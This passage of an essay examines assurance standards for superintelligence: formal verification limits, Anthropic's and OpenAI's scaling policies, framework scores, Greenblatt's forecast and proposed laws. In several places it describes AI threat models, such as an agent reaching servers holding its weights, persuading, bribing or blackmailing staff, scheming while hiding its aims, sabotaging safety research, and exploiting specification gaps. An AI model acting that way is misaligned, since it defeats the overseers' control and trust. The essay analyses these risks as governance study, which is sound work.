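A proof that a system is safe may also stop applying once the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that no method can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether its next version will still be safe. He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. I think this conclusion is too strong, because a fixed checker outside the system could block any change that lacks a proof that the new version meets the old specification. The system could still change under this rule, though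 it would lose some harmless improvements for which it could not find a proof.

### Programs written to be provable

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, is the main reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. It points out that no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a developer needs a proof only for the program it chooses to write, not a method that works for every program. Engineers could also design a superintelligence not to run arbitrary programs.

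CSER is right about the logic, and even the pessimistic *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that these limits do not make every restricted system hard to verify. CSER also warns that a program that is predictable in principle may be too complicated to predict in practice.

Whether a system could remain a superintelligence under such restrictions is less clear. Today's AI agents write and run code, so they can run almost any program. A developer could put a gatekeeper between the agent and the computer that lets through only programs that come with a proof of safety. Rice's theorem would not prevent this, because the gatekeeper is allowed to refuse safe programs when it cannot verify that they are safe. Pérez-Acle recommends this kind of arrangement. The agent's usefulness would depend on how much of its work came with proofs.

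Melo and colleagues propose building AI from components that engineers have already proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve the proof. They also describe a filter for any model that is certain to finish its calculation, in which a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. The filtered system is then safe by the judge's standard, so the whole difficulty is in writing the judge. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result. As they acknowledge in the preprint, making sure that a system stops does not make it safe. Its safety can then be determined in principle, but the computation could take longer than the age of the universe.

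The theorems therefore do not rule out proof as a standard for superintelligence, but they make it unwise to train a system first and hope to find a proof afterwards. This is a problem for current AI development, in which nobody chooses the program that training produces.

### What AI mathematics changed

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing verifiable code and finding the proofs. The best AI system they cited could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one large library, up from 56.5% for a system from two years earlier. They expected AI to overtake people before long. In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and some of their results were formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

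This makes the standard more realistic than it was when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote. Verifying software used to take years of work by rare specialists. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with roughly 9,000 lines of code, whose proof took about 20 person-years. If AI can settle questions that mathematicians failed to answer for decades, such proofs should take far less work.

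But mathematicians had already stated those famous problems exactly, often in a line or two, and none of them required a model of the world. Nobody has such a statement for the safety of a superintelligence. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must produce a list in the right order. A program that always produces an empty list meets that specification. The programmer would soon notice and add that the list must contain the original items. But a specification of "does not cause loss of control" could be thousands of pages long, with gaps that nobody noticed.

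Such gaps could even become more dangerous as proofs get easier to produce. An AI searching millions of designs for a useful one that provably meets the specification may well find one that exploits a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this problem with any simplified definition of harm, and conclude that a specification for a powerful system may have to be highly accurate.

They also expect AI to help write specifications by criticising drafts and finding cases where two drafts conflict. That could work well for narrow properties, but for broad ones people would still have to judge whether the final text captured what they wanted, perhaps with advice from the system it was supposed to restrain. World models have a similar weakness, since observations can show that a model is wrong but cannot prove that it is right everywhere. Nobody has shown that AI makes writing specifications or building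 world models much easier or more reliable, as it has done for finding proofs.

The theorem-proving systems of 2026 also make Russell's formal oracle look more practical. He suggested it as a way to keep much of the economic value of AI if the alternative was to shut AI down. But an oracle that only proved theorems would not be a superintelligence, because it could not do most other things people can do.

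The most immediate use of easily produced proofs may be in the equipment around an AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro list computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue. These properties are much easier to specify than "safe". In a safety case for a coding agent, a proof that the agent cannot reach the servers holding its weights would be far better evidence than three weeks of failed attempts by a team of testers. The proof would still depend on the hardware behaving as modelled and on nobody breaking the encryption.

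It would also depend on the staff, since an agent that cannot break into a server may be able to persuade an employee to let it in. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be capable of persuasion, bribery and blackmail. They would therefore replace human discretion at the most dangerous facilities with secure hardware that allows an action only under exact conditions. People would have to get those conditions right in advance, including for emergencies that nobody had foreseen.

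## How assurance standards have fared in company policy and law

No government yet requires developers to meet any of these standards before building superintelligence. The closest equivalents have been AI companies' own safety policies, and the most influential of these no longer includes its central promise.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by the research group GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

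On paper, the company had the burden of proof. It compared each notably stronger model with a list of capability thresholds. Unless it could show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and add the matching safeguards. If it could not add them, it had to find equally good temporary measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until security was strong enough.

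One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case", much like a safety case, explaining how it had made the risk from a model pursuing the wrong goals acceptably low.

The policy had large gaps, though. Anthropic never defined "acceptable" and had not yet written the safeguards for the most dangerous models. Its chief executive and one designated officer decided whether the company had complied. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

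### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that threshold and the requirement to write an affirmative case. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

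The new version also dropped the language that implied Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It now lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that a developer whose AI could dramatically speed up research should make a "strong argument" that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still endorses something like a safety case as the right standard, but it no longer promises to meet it if other developers don't.

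Anthropic has replaced its old promises with a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. One goal was to build an automated method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early.

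Anthropic's main reason for the change was the rival-developer argument that if careful companies stop and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second reason: a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a costly pause. This is a weakness in any standard that lets a company assess itself, but an outside assessor would also solve it.

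Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because reporting high risk would cause less alarm than pausing or breaking a promise. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They came to accept the new version partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic, but it also suggests the original promise provided little assurance.

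### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and commits the company to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, and Anthropic must match them. Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and some of them are careless, the situation critics of the AI race fear most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

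A model counts as highly capable if it crosses a new threshold for automated research. One way it can do so is if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, so a year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Under the July wording, the company's third in less than five months, the threshold is not met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

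In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. According to its share prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the policy attaches its main duties to highly capable models, so it is unclear which of those duties, if any, the decision triggered.

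METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had already examined the question with unusual access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the prospectus change, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

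Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured as a safety case. One of its eight main claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. This claim rests on four narrower ones, each of which is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the four not sharing a flaw. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, and Claude belongs to the model family being assessed.

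*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The technology writer Michael Parekh notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

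Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was nearly speechless at how short the 14-day wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and six of the legal minimum Amodei proposes would total 12 to 18 months.

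The November measures are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without a law forcing it to. But the waiting period is not a standard of assurance, since it ends after 14 days whatever the researchers have found.

### OpenAI's conditions

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. This condition applies only to deployment, so a company could still build such a system without meeting it. OpenAI did not specify what evidence would meet the condition or who would judge.

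OpenAI's safety framework is more specific about particular abilities. The company must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, and during development as well if the model reaches the "Critical" level. It commits to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). For hacking, the Critical level means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

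In August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had reached this level. If the 2025 wording still applied, the company had to specify adequate safeguards or stop development. This requirement is one of the clearest halt conditions any AI company has published, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Stelling and colleagues add that the commitment does not cover withdrawing a model already in use.

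### How the company frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies in late 2025. They used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, divided among four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

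Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems.

The companies did worst on the points most important to a risk ceiling. None stated both the probability and the severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. No company scored above 50% on the commitment to stop if safeguards fall short. Measures against loss of control were among the weakest parts of the frameworks.

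These scores measure what companies have written, so a company could score well with a badly designed process or without following a good one. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3.0 would probably lose marks for dropping the pause and might gain some for its Risk Reports.

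### Greenblatt's forecast

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, predicted that companies would probably fail to make a "high-assurance" safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Such a case would show, for example, that a company's total contribution to existential risk over its lifetime was below 0.25%. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of succeeding if they built such AI within four years.

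Greenblatt's first reason was security. A convincing case would probably have to show that the most capable governments could not steal the model even if they made it a top priority. He thought no company was likely to reach that level of security in four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity.

The other main obstacle was scheming. Greenblatt considered it fairly likely from the start and did not expect enough evidence to rule it out. He saw about a 15% chance that the evidence would lower his estimate to around 3%. Even then, the developer would need further arguments to reduce the estimated risk by a factor of 12, to below 0.25%. Monitoring and restrictions might provide some of that reduction, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would place too great a burden on the company.

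AI could speed up safety research. Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, this might be worth six extra years of work. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to sabotage the research, so those systems would need a safety case of their own.

He also predicted that no company would pause alone just because it could not make the case. A pause might have to last many years, and the company would lose its place at the frontier. He thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its lead to reduce the danger from others. He expected that some companies would stop if their leaders came to believe the risk was above 50%.

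These are one researcher's judgements, and several of the numbers are rough guesses. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 were close to what he had predicted a year earlier. The company's delays in November went slightly against his prediction, but he was writing about pauses lasting years.

### Who has to prove what

Laws can bind every company in a country, which partly answers the rival-developer argument. These laws differ most in what happens when nobody can prove that a system is either safe or dangerous.

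*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises the strictest American bill, which has not become law. The least strict is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. The table compares these with two laws in force, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and with a treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in November 2025.

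| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill, superintelligence | No showing is enough to earn permission | Nobody may build it |
| Sanders and Casar bill, other advanced AI | A new agency must first set rules and a review process | The pause lasts until the rules exist, and the rules then decide |
| Proposed treaty | Someone must show that development can proceed without catastrophic risk | The halt continues |
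| EU AI Act | The company must assess and reduce serious risks, but the Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" to order further measures | The model can stay on the market |
| California's SB 53 | The state must show that a company broke its own published framework | The company can go ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The company can go ahead |

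The Sanders and Casar ban contains no standard of assurance, so a developer with a complete proof of safety would be in the same legal position as one with no evidence. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, as any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably qualify, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

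Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of the rule in aviation. That burden would be especially hard to meet with a superintelligence, because the company holds most of the evidence and a model that was hiding its aims would leave little to show a judge. A 10% chance of catastrophe at some unknown time also might not count as "imminent". The draft's rule does protect companies from officials acting on speculation, which is a reasonable aim for ordinary software.

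Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict or recall a general-purpose model and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that requires them to submit a safety framework. But they do not need the Commission's approval before training a model, and a company that never offered its superintelligence in the EU could fall outside the Act.

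California relies on the companies' own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give a company a reason to keep its commitments, but also a reason to make fewer of them, since the state cannot fine it for failing to pause if it has already removed its commitment to do so.

The proposed treaty comes closest to the approach of the Statement on Superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned research towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips to verify compliance. Development could resume once it no longer carried catastrophic risks, so someone would still need a standard for deciding when that was true.

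### The case against a ban

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants laws requiring risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

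The first reason is a serious objection to a ban in one country. Sanders and Casar try to answer it by making an international ban the aim of American policy, backed by export controls, but their domestic ban would apply whether or not other countries agreed. Amodei's third reason is harder to accept as an argument about the burden of proof, because under a standard of assurance he would have to demonstrate his belief that safe development is possible. His promise to stop also reverses the burden, because Anthropic would keep building until it became convinced of the danger.

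Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This meets part of Amodei's objection, since whether the pause continued would depend on what China did, but it requires American officials to judge correctly how far behind China is.

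Another drawback of a permanent ban is that it gives companies no reason to work out how to show that a superintelligence would be safe. A ban that ended once someone met a stated standard would give them a reason to do so, but also a reason to lobby for a weak standard. Congress can amend its own laws, so it could wait for better evidence before deciding whether to include such a standard, but any later exception would still have to specify what a developer must show and who decides whether they have shown it.
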